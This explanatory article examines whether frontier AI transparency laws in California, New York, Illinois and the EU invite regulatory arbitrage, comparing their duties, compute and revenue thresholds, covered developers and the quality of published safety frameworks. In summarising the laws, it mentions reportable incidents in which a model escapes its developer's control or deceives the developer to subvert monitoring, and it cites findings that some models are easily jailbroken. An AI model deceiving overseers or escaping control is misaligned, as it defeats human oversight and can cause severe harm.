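# Is the risk of regulatory arbitrage under frontier AI transparency laws overstated?

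## What do the frontier AI transparency laws require, and what would count as arbitrage?

Frontier AI transparency laws require developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they manage the most severe risks from those models and to report serious incidents to a public authority. California enacted the first such law in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed within ten months. The European Union imposes comparable duties through its AI Act, which also governs many other uses of AI. The three state laws require disclosure but do not set a safety standard that a model must meet before release.

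The rules differ between jurisdictions, but a developer can sell the same model in all of them over the internet. It could therefore engage in regulatory arbitrage, which means exploiting those differences to reduce its legal burden while keeping most of its business. The term comes from finance, where a bank may book its loans through whichever country has the lightest capital rules.

### What the laws require

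California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026, and the other two state laws take much of their wording from it. It concerns foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many different tasks. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, a foundation model becomes a frontier model once its training has used more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

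Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer and must publish a transparency report with each new release. The basic report contains little more than the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large frontier developers, whose revenue combined with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. They must also publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

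"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of three forms: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human supervision; or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

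SB 53 lists ten topics that a safety framework must address, including risk thresholds, mitigations and the security of unreleased models, but it lets each developer decide how to address them. A developer chooses its own thresholds and must then comply with them, because breaking its own framework is a violation, just as failing to publish one is. Developers therefore partly determine how demanding their own obligations are, which strongly affects what form evasion can take.

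The laws are designed so that only rare incidents trigger a report. A developer must report theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model), tampering with them, or loss of control of the model, but only if death or injury results. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, and any case outside a test in which a model deceives the developer to subvert monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

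New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeats California's definitions almost word for word. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the deployment of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* (2025). Governor Hochul negotiated a "chapter amendment", a law revising the one she had signed, which dropped the deployment ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

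Some differences between the two laws remain. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it knows enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. It also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement naming their major owners and to share the cost of administering the law. New York's Department of Financial Services may consider additional reporting requirements by regulation, so the state's rules could diverge from California's without a new statute. Unlike the RAISE Act, SB 53 protects employees who report dangers or violations.

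Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, goes further on one point by requiring each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted material and judges whether the company has substantially complied. The company then has 30 days to publish the report with appropriate redactions.

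The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is headquartered. These providers must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not require a public safety framework. The Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet their duties, asks them to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

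| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU general-purpose AI duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds as California | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties presumed above 10^25 operations |
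| What they publish | Safety framework; transparency report per model | Same | Same, plus redacted audit report | Training-content summary; under the Code, summaries of framework and model report where necessary |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, by type of harm |
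| Audit | None | None | Annual and independent | No annual audit; the Code calls for outside evaluation in many cases |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 |

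Developers have little room for arbitrage among the three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the statutes "substantially harmonized" and regards them as a de facto national standard. Another law firm's client alert, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), advises developers that compliance programs built for California and New York should need only modest adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audit. The difference in reporting deadlines also gives little advantage to a developer subject to both California's 15 days and New York's 72 hours, because it has to prepare a report within 72 hours anyway.

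The state laws differ more from the EU's rules than from one another. The EU presumes systemic risk at a tenth of the compute threshold in the state laws, and its maximum fine rises with a company's turnover. For a developer with $10 billion in turnover, the EU maximum is $300 million. California's maximum stays at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's revenue. All three states fine only large frontier developers for failing to publish or report, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model has duties under these laws but does not face those fines.

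### Five ways to carry less of the burden

*Relocating* means moving a company's headquarters, staff or training runs to a place with lighter rules. Filippo Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold, who study the political economy of AI regulation, suggest that President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several of the previous administration's AI safety measures, may encourage companies to shift operations to the United States. Moving between American states would achieve less, because the RAISE Act applies to any frontier model deployed or operating even partly in New York, wherever its developer is based.

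*Withholding* a product means delaying it in one jurisdiction, or never releasing it there, while selling it in others. Meta and Apple have both delayed or avoided launching AI models in Europe, and Lancieri and colleagues note that the companies cited legal uncertainty. It is unclear whether transparency duties contributed to those delays, since a product launched in Europe must also comply with privacy and competition law.

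A developer can also *stay outside the legal definitions*. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. The EU would presume that the model carries systemic risk, but none of the three state laws would treat it as a frontier model. The company could sell it in Los Angeles and New York without publishing anything under the state laws.

*Complying only on paper* is harder to detect. A large frontier developer might publish a framework that addresses all ten of California's topics in language so general that no release would breach it. It could post the same document in every jurisdiction. A court might find such a framework inadequate, but only if someone brought a case, and only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty under SB 53.

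*Pressing for weaker rules* covers lobbying, campaign spending and efforts to win over a regulator. Lancieri and colleagues say that the French developer Mistral partly succeeded in shifting EU rules towards its interests, and they regard Ireland's privacy regulator as captured by the technology companies it supervises.

Lobbying for weaker rules is better treated as a separate response to regulation than as arbitrage. Arbitrage, in the strict sense, exploits differences between existing rules. Lobbying aims to change the rules, and if it succeeds, every competitor faces lighter requirements, including those that stayed and complied. The two are connected when a company threatens to build elsewhere unless a bill is weakened. The strength of that threat depends on whether building elsewhere is feasible, but the company may get what it wants without moving anything.

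Staying outside the definitions and complying on paper are also borderline cases, because a company could do either even if only one law existed. They become arbitrage when the company exploits differences between jurisdictions, such as by designing a model to fall between the European and American thresholds, or by writing one framework to the standard of the least demanding enforcer. Withdrawing fully from a market is not arbitrage, because arbitrage requires the company to keep its business there.

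### The worry

One reason to take arbitrage seriously is that a developer can train a model in one country, store it in another and serve customers in a third, so territorial rules constrain a model less than they do a factory or a bank branch. Another is that the fines the states can impose are small relative to the companies' wealth.

The kind of harm also matters. When a multinational company shifts its profits to a tax haven, the loss is roughly proportional to the profits shifted. But a single developer outside effective oversight could cause the kind of disaster that SB 53 describes, by releasing a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Regulating every other developer would not protect people from that, even in the strictest jurisdiction. On this view, even a low rate of evasion is dangerous. Governments may also weaken their laws before any company moves, because they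 expect companies to leave, and a count of relocations would miss that damage.

Developers themselves invoke this competition between jurisdictions. When the British government consulted on copyright and AI, OpenAI's *Response to UK copyright consultation* observed that "laws are set by nations but technologies are borderless" and argued that Britain's rules must help the country compete with other jurisdictions for AI investment, infrastructure and talent. OpenAI asked for a broad exception for text and data mining, which would let developers analyze copyrighted works without seeking permission. The dispute concerned copyright rather than safety disclosure, and a company arguing for a rule it wants has reason to stress how mobile investment is. Still, the response shows a leading developer presenting lighter rules as a way for a country to attract the industry's business.

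In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) extends the worry from companies to states. Abiri describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a nation must dismantle safety oversight to win the AI race. Each government removes safeguards because it fears its rivals will do so first, and all of them end up more exposed. Abiri considers this a bad bargain even for a government that cares only about its own power, because technical leads do not last. According to the article, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent within thirteen months.

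Abiri also argues that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty, which supports the view that the risk is overstated. If so, companies have less reason to flee regulation than governments suppose, and the main danger comes from legislators who believe the threat, even if very little arbitrage occurs.

### A model of the choice

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold set out the logic of these decisions as a sequential game, in which each side moves after seeing what the other has done. They develop it in a law journal article, *AI regulation* (2025). Within a single jurisdiction the game has four steps:

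1. The government decides whether to regulate. It may decline because the harms look small, because enforcement would cost too much or because industry has captured it. The outcome is then *no local regulation*.
2. If the government regulates, companies decide whether to comply or evade. Compliance leads to *local adaptation*, in which companies adjust their models and services to the country's rules.
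3. If companies evade, the government decides whether to enforce harder, for instance by extending its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. If it tolerates the evasion, the outcome is *partial evasion*: some companies comply, others do not, and non-compliant products stay on the market.
4. If the government does enforce harder, companies may leave. The outcome is *market withdrawal*, and the authors cite the departure of Google and Meta from China over its censorship laws.

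A company compares three costs: the cost of complying (*c*), the cost of evading (*e*), which includes expected fines, lost trust and the expense of the workaround itself, and the value of the business it would lose by leaving (*v*). If it weighs only these costs, it will choose the option with the lowest one. Since *e* depends on what the government will do at the third step, companies have more reason to evade at the second if they expect the government to tolerate it. This is why the authors expect compliance where companies fear that regulators will escalate.

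The model describes relocation and market withdrawal well. It fits paper compliance less well, because it treats complying and evading as distinct choices. A developer that writes its own safety framework can lower *c* by promising less and still keep every promise. The model also fits partial withholding less well, though the paper counts refusals to launch products in Europe as market withdrawal. A company that holds back one product keeps the revenue from its others, so it gives up far less than *v*.

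Lancieri and colleagues then consider many governments and companies acting at once. Governments may tolerate differences between their rules, negotiate harmonization, see one powerful jurisdiction's rules spread to the rest of the world (the "Brussels effect") or split into separate national regimes. In their view, governments that tolerate differences accept some arbitrage, while those that insist on their own rules regardless of the consequences push companies towards making separate products for different countries, which sacrifices economies of scale.

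In 2025 they forecast "strategic fragmentation", with cooperation only where it brings clear economic gains. Since then, three American states have adopted nearly identical definitions of who must disclose what. That is closer to harmonization than to fragmentation, but it happened within one country and is weak evidence of whether the US, the EU and China will converge.

### The skeptical case and its test

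Skeptics make four claims about developers subject to these laws:

- The laws cover very few companies, so regulators and rivals can watch each of them closely.
- Most of these companies already publish safety frameworks and system cards (documents released with a model that report its capabilities, tests and safeguards), so avoiding the laws would save them little.
- A developer that visibly evaded the rules would lose reputation and staff.
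- California, New York and the EU are too valuable to leave.

In the model, existing publication lowers *c*, close scrutiny and a damaged reputation raise *e*, and valuable markets raise *v*. The claims therefore support one another, but they apply more to some forms of arbitrage than to others. The value of the Californian market gives a company a strong reason not to leave California, but no reason to write a demanding safety framework once it has decided to stay. Scrutiny and reputation also deter only the arbitrage that outsiders can notice.

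The claim that the risk is overstated is testable only if it means that arbitrage produces fewer or less harmful cases than those who warn of it predict. The warnings seldom include numbers, so they can only be checked roughly, by asking whether the predicted moves have happened, how often, and with what damage. A count of cases alone could mislead. Ten products that reach Europe six months late may inconvenience many customers without adding to catastrophic risk, while one empty framework from a leading developer could hide the information the laws are meant to reveal.

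The record is also short. SB 53 has been in force for nine months, the RAISE Act and SB 315 have not yet taken effect, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026. The absence of relocations so far is weak evidence of what developers will do once the Illinois audits begin or the Commission imposes its first large fine. It is even weaker evidence about paper compliance, which would not show up as relocation.

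## How few developers are covered, and does that make avoidance harder?

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the maker of Grok) are almost certainly large frontier developers under the state laws. Google and Meta probably are too, and Microsoft might be. The count is uncertain because most leading developers do not disclose how much computing power they use to train their models.

New York should soon publish an official list of large frontier developers. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported that the state opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026 and that these developers must register by 1 January 2027. From that date, the RAISE Act also requires the state to publish the names of developers that have filed (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). Infobae and The Paypers, a trade news site,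 name only OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register.

The list will show only the companies that filed. Each company decides for itself whether the law covers it, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from November 2026, advises developers to write down their computing assumptions and their affiliates' revenue. A company that wrongly placed itself outside the law would be missing from the list, and outsiders would struggle to prove the mistake. California's legislators saw this difficulty. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that the state's Department of Technology must consider whether outsiders can verify who meets the definitions when it recommends changes to them. New York's penalty specifically for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of any large frontier developer's revenue.

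### Applying the two tests

All six likely candidates exceed the revenue threshold. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft each take in more than $100 billion a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic each took in billions in 2025. SpaceXAI belongs to the same group as the rocket company SpaceX, and the laws count affiliates' revenue, as Kilpatrick's *California Enacts the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53)* explains. California's legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million while drafting SB 53, but the change excluded none of the six.

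The compute test is much harder to apply. In mid-2025 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, listed 33 models that it believed had used more than 10^25 operations. Only two of its numerical estimates exceed 10^26. Epoch rates its estimate for Grok 3, 4.6 × 10^26, as high-precision. It calls its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, speculative, with a plausible range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. In September 2026 Epoch still gave Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run. Other developers may well have trained larger models since without publishing the figures.

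It was unclear in 2025 whether OpenAI had crossed the threshold. Epoch put GPT-4.5 below it, at 6.4 × 10^25, and gave no figure for several other OpenAI models, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited outside analysts who thought recent models from OpenAI and xAI had crossed it. The disagreement matters less now because training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch. One year of such growth would take OpenAI from GPT-4.5's level past the threshold, to 3.2 × 10^26.

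Similar reasoning applies to Google and Meta. Epoch has no figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its preliminary estimate for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was 5.2 × 10^25 while the model was still in training. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) ranks both companies among the five largest frontier developers by computing capacity, so it would be surprising if neither had crossed the threshold by late 2026.

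Microsoft is the most doubtful of the six. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies and names Microsoft among them, but Epoch reviewed Microsoft's releases and listed none above even 10^25. Selling OpenAI's models through its cloud service would not bring Microsoft under New York's law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. The same Brookings article also claims that no current model comes within several orders of magnitude of the threshold, which Epoch's estimate for Grok 3 contradicts.

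| Developer | Public evidence on compute | Revenue above $500 million | Status under the state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26; Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 | Yes, with affiliates | Clearly covered |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25; later models undisclosed | Yes | Clearly covered; compute inferred, but press reports name it as having to register |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, speculative | Yes | Clearly covered, on the same basis as OpenAI |
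| Google | Undisclosed | Yes | Probably covered; inferred from its resources |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth at 5.2 × 10^25, preliminary | Yes | Probably covered; inferred from its resources |
| Microsoft | No model of its own on Epoch's list | Yes | Uncertain |
| ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia | 1.1 to 2.5 × 10^25 in mid-2025 | Yes | Outside, unless they have since trained larger models |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | Below 10^26 on 2025 estimates | Matters only if they pass the compute test | Outside, with the same caveat |

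These estimates are rough. When Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores, it is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model it places between about 4.5 × 10^25 and 2.2 × 10^26 could be on either side of the American threshold.

More companies exceed the EU's lower threshold. The 33 models on Epoch's list came from 12 developers, including Mistral, ByteDance and Nvidia, although some of the 12 may not sell those models in Europe.

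The number of developers covered in the United States may not stay small either. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. By 2030 the central figure exceeds 200. One developer can account for several models, so the number of companies will grow more slowly. The largest training runs of 2030 would also be far above 10^26, and Epoch expects only about 11 new models that year to come within a factor of ten of them. Legislators could therefore keep the group small by raising the threshold, but the law would then no longer cover developers that trail the leaders.

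### What small numbers make easier

A frontier developer that breaks the rules cannot expect to escape notice the way a restaurant owner might when inspectors can visit only some restaurants. Only five or six developers are likely to be covered, so there are not many obscure firms to police, and anyone can check the developers' websites to see whether they have posted safety frameworks.

Regulators can also read each document closely. New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review guide. A new research center at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help the state review companies' frameworks, Infobae reports. Outside government, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps an index called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which names companies that promised a framework but have not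 published one.

This scrutiny raises the expected fine, which is the probability of detection and punishment multiplied by the size of the fine. Because so few developers are covered, the chance of detecting one that simply fails to publish is close to 100%, but the fine for a first violation is still at most $1 million. Scrutiny therefore deters a rich company mainly if detection has other consequences, such as the loss of customers or staff.

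METR's index offers a rough test of whether visibility alone leads companies to comply. By December 2025 it listed six companies, including Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), that had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit but had not published a framework. Anyone could see the gap, and it persisted. The commitments carried no legal penalty, so the comparison with a statute is imperfect, but it suggests that skeptics should not assume a company will be made to comply just because its noncompliance is noticed.

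Developers' visibility also does less to prevent avoidance once they have published a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers' frameworks, found commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to tell whether companies have kept them. A regulator watching six companies has time to press each one for detail, but the state laws let developers choose most of the wording.

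### What a single defection would hide

When only a few companies develop the leading models, each company's failure to disclose safety information is more serious. Between November 2025 and June 2026, six models in succession set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. OpenAI developed four of them, according to Epoch AI's data. If OpenAI had stopped publishing safety information during those months, the public would have lost it for two thirds of the record-setting models.

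If *n* developers are equally important and each defects independently with probability *q*, the expected share of the frontier that is hidden is *q*, regardless of *n*. The probability that at least one defects is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 5%, this is 23% for five developers and more than 99% for a hundred. With five developers, a defection is less likely, but each one hides 20% of the frontier instead of 1%.

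Whether having few developers is reassuring therefore depends on the harm. If a single unsupervised developer could cause a catastrophe, and each would be about as dangerous as any other, it is safer to have five than a hundred. If the concern is how much of the frontier the public can see, having few developers helps only to the extent that scrutiny lowers *q*. The assumption that developers decide independently is also generous, because rivals watch one another closely, and one that avoided the law unpunished could persuade others to follow.

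### Developers the laws do not reach

The second reply to the skeptics does not depend on anyone defecting. Suppose a software company in New York switches from Claude to GLM, a family of models from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and runs it on rented American servers. It can do this because GLM is open-weight, meaning that Z.ai releases the model's parameters for others to download and run. The software company and the server owner are not frontier developers, because they only use or host someone else's model. If Z.ai trained the model with fewer than 10^26 operations, it is not a frontier developer either. In that case, none of the three companies owes New York a report, and none has broken or evaded a rule.

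SB 53 can apply to a company based anywhere, including China, if it makes its models available to users in California, Kilpatrick notes. The compute test excludes these Chinese companies. In October 2025, DeepSeek's latest models fell below its threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment, even though US government testing had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

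Z.ai's current position is harder to judge. In mid-2025, Epoch estimated the training compute of its GLM-4-Plus at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and a newer model trained with three times as much would exceed the compute threshold. Z.ai would then have to publish a basic transparency report for that model, but it would need a safety framework only if its group's revenue also exceeded $500 million. To enforce either duty, a state would have to pursue a company in Beijing.

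A heavily funded American start-up could also train a frontier model while earning little. It would have to publish the basic report and notify the state of serious incidents, but it would not need a framework. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. That leaves room for newcomers, although much of the remaining capacity serves other purposes.

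Algorithmic progress may leave more developers uncovered. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which favors the law's limited scope, warns that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could achieve with 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 2028 what took 10^26 in late 2025. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

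How much this matters depends on how far the uncovered models trail the leaders. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its Capabilities Index, compared with its earlier estimate of three months. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* therefore overstates how far open-weight models have caught up on capability.

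The gap looks somewhat wider for cyberattacks, one of the dangers that the state laws name. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on narrow tasks and Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on longer exercises. The institute concluded that GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by four to seven months, whereas earlier open-weight models had trailed by six to ten. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" in this field than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

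A dangerous capability that a covered developer describes in a transparency report could thus appear about half a year later in a model whose developer does not have to publish one. The earlier report would still give governments and security teams some warning, but they would not learn from it what safeguards the later model has. If that model is open-weight, nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

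This shift resembles what climate economists call leakage, when a carbon tax in one country causes production to grow in another even though no factory moves. It weakens the laws' coverage, but it is not arbitrage. The New York software company had no duties under the RAISE Act to escape, and it probably chose GLM for its price or because it could run the model on servers of its choice. The cost of writing a safety framework is unlikely to explain much of the price difference.

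The same shift would become arbitrage if a covered developer arranged it to reduce its own duties. The laws add affiliates' revenue together, which blocks the simplest version, where a developer moves a model into a subsidiary with little revenue. They offer less protection if the developer licenses a frontier model from an independent start-up, which would owe only the basic report and notice of serious incidents.

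## How much of what the laws require do developers already publish?

All six developers that SB 53 probably covers had published a safety framework before the law took effect. Other duties in the new laws had little or no precedent. For example, hardly any company regularly sent a government summaries of the risks from its internal use of AI, or paid an auditor to check that it followed its own framework.

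Arbitrage saves a developer only the cost of duties it would not perform without the law. Suppose a company spends $5 million a year on the testing and writing behind its framework and system cards, and a law that requires both adds $500,000 for lawyers and filings. If the company avoided the law but kept its usual practice, it would save $500,000, not $5.5 million. In the model of Lancieri and colleagues, this smaller sum is the relevant part of *c*, the cost of complying.

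However, a company gives up some freedom when the law starts to apply, even if the text of its framework stays the same. It can abandon a voluntary framework that becomes inconvenient, but it risks a fine for breaking one it has published under SB 53. Escaping the law would restore that freedom.

### Which duties are new

Companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By December 2025 twelve had done so, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. In the findings of SB 53 (reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K*, a 2026 dataset of compliance rules and cases), California's legislators described publication as an industry best practice but added that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

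The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that companies' voluntary frameworks defined risk levels differently, set different intervals for testing models and committed them to different responses if a model proved too dangerous. Some provided for deleting the model's weights, and others only for pausing development. SB 53 leaves most of these choices to the developer, so a company with an existing framework mainly had to check it against the law's ten topics.

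System cards were common too, and they usually contain more than the basic transparency report. Large developers' reports must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks, and some of these developers had less practice at making such assessments. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS's comparison of nine approaches to frontier AI, cites a 2025 finding that only three of seven leading firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

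Incident reporting was a less established practice before the state laws. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies' safety practices, notes that OpenAI publishes regular reports on malicious uses of its systems that it has disrupted. But a company that reports voluntarily can choose which cases to describe and when. The state laws set a deadline and name the authority that must receive the report.

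The duty to report on the risks of internal use is newer still. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that large frontier developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of these risks every three months, unless they specify another reasonable schedule. Companies had given these risks uneven attention. Google DeepMind has added internal use to its framework, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging OpenAI to assess the risks before deploying a model widely among its own staff.

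Illinois's annual audit is the requirement that differs most from what developers already do. Outside experts test what some models can do before release, but an audit checks whether a company has followed its own rules. CSIS reports that legislators in both California and New York considered requiring outside evaluation, then dropped it.

| Duty | Practice before the laws | What the laws add |
|---|---|---|
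| Safety framework | Twelve companies had published one, including all six that are probably covered | Required topics, and fines for breaking the framework |
| System card or transparency report | Common, but with uneven coverage of catastrophic risks | Minimum content for each new frontier model |
| Incident report | Some voluntary accounts of misuse | Deadlines and a public authority as recipient |
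| Summary of risks from internal use | Little precedent | Regular summaries to California, quarterly by default |
| Independent audit | Outside testing of some models | Annual audit of compliance, in Illinois only, from 2028 |
| EU training-data summary | Little precedent | Public summary on the Commission's template |

If companies mainly avoid duties that are new to them, the framework requirement is the least likely to prompt arbitrage and the Illinois audit requirement is the most likely. Almost all the evidence so far comes from the framework requirement.

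### What the covered developers have published

Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It announced its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, and describes how the company would respond to a safety incident. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had endorsed SB 53, partly because the law gives developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures.

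OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, serves as both its safety framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU's Code of Practice. This weakens the case for arbitrage between California and Europe, because OpenAI would still need most of the document if it avoided one of the two jurisdictions.

Both companies kept their older voluntary frameworks alongside the new ones. OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework, which predates SB 53, remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic still has its Responsible Scaling Policy.

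When a developer keeps two documents, a state may be able to enforce only the narrower one, leaving the more ambitious one voluntary. For example, if OpenAI makes a promise only in its Preparedness Framework, breaking that promise probably does not violate SB 53, although a court might disagree.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each issued a version of their framework between July and September 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025). By June 2026 all three had published fuller versions. The Institute found that the leading developers' updated frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides whether a model is too dangerous to release.

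The Institute's index is the most useful independent check on these documents. For the July 2026 edition, seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Four of the indicators concern safety frameworks and cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute averages the reviewers' grades. The reviewers judge companies against an absolute standard of good practice, not against SB 53's ten topics, so a company with a poor grade may still comply with the law.

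The previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), appeared in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. The safety-framework grades for the five probable large frontier developers in both editions were:

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |

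Two grades rose, two fell and one stayed the same. No grade moved by more than one step, and changes that small could easily reflect the reviewers' discretion. If SB 53 had forced companies to write much better frameworks, the grades should have improved more clearly, unless the reviewers also became stricter as models grew more capable. More likely, the law mostly gave legal force to what companies were already writing.

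A published framework may also have little effect on what a company does. xAI reported in a survey for the 2025 index that it had substantially implemented its framework (Future of Life Institute, 2025). But the 2026 reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a breach of its risk thresholds to a deployment decision. CSIS reports that another group, SaferAI, rated every company's risk management weak or very weak, with the best scoring 34 percent.

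### Who signed the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

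The AI Act's duties apply to Meta and xAI as much as to the signatories, so refusing to sign is not arbitrage. A company that doesn't sign has to find another way to show that it complies, without the recognized one that signing offers. It may hope to do less that way, but it risks the Commission finding its alternative inadequate.

Signing the Code is weak evidence of openness. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, found that signatories' documentation scored only marginally higher overall than that of other companies. Signatories did better mainly on information for customers, such as intended uses and licensing. Signing made little difference on training data, bias and energy use, where the EU rules chiefly seek more disclosure. Signatories may also have to publish little. The Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral, a signatory, last of nine companies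 in July 2026 and urged it to publish a full safety framework, which the Code does not require.

### A duty without precedent

The EU's requirement to publish a summary of training data is a better test of how companies treat an unfamiliar duty. Providers must use a template that the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". The AI Office could not enforce the duty in its first year, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes.

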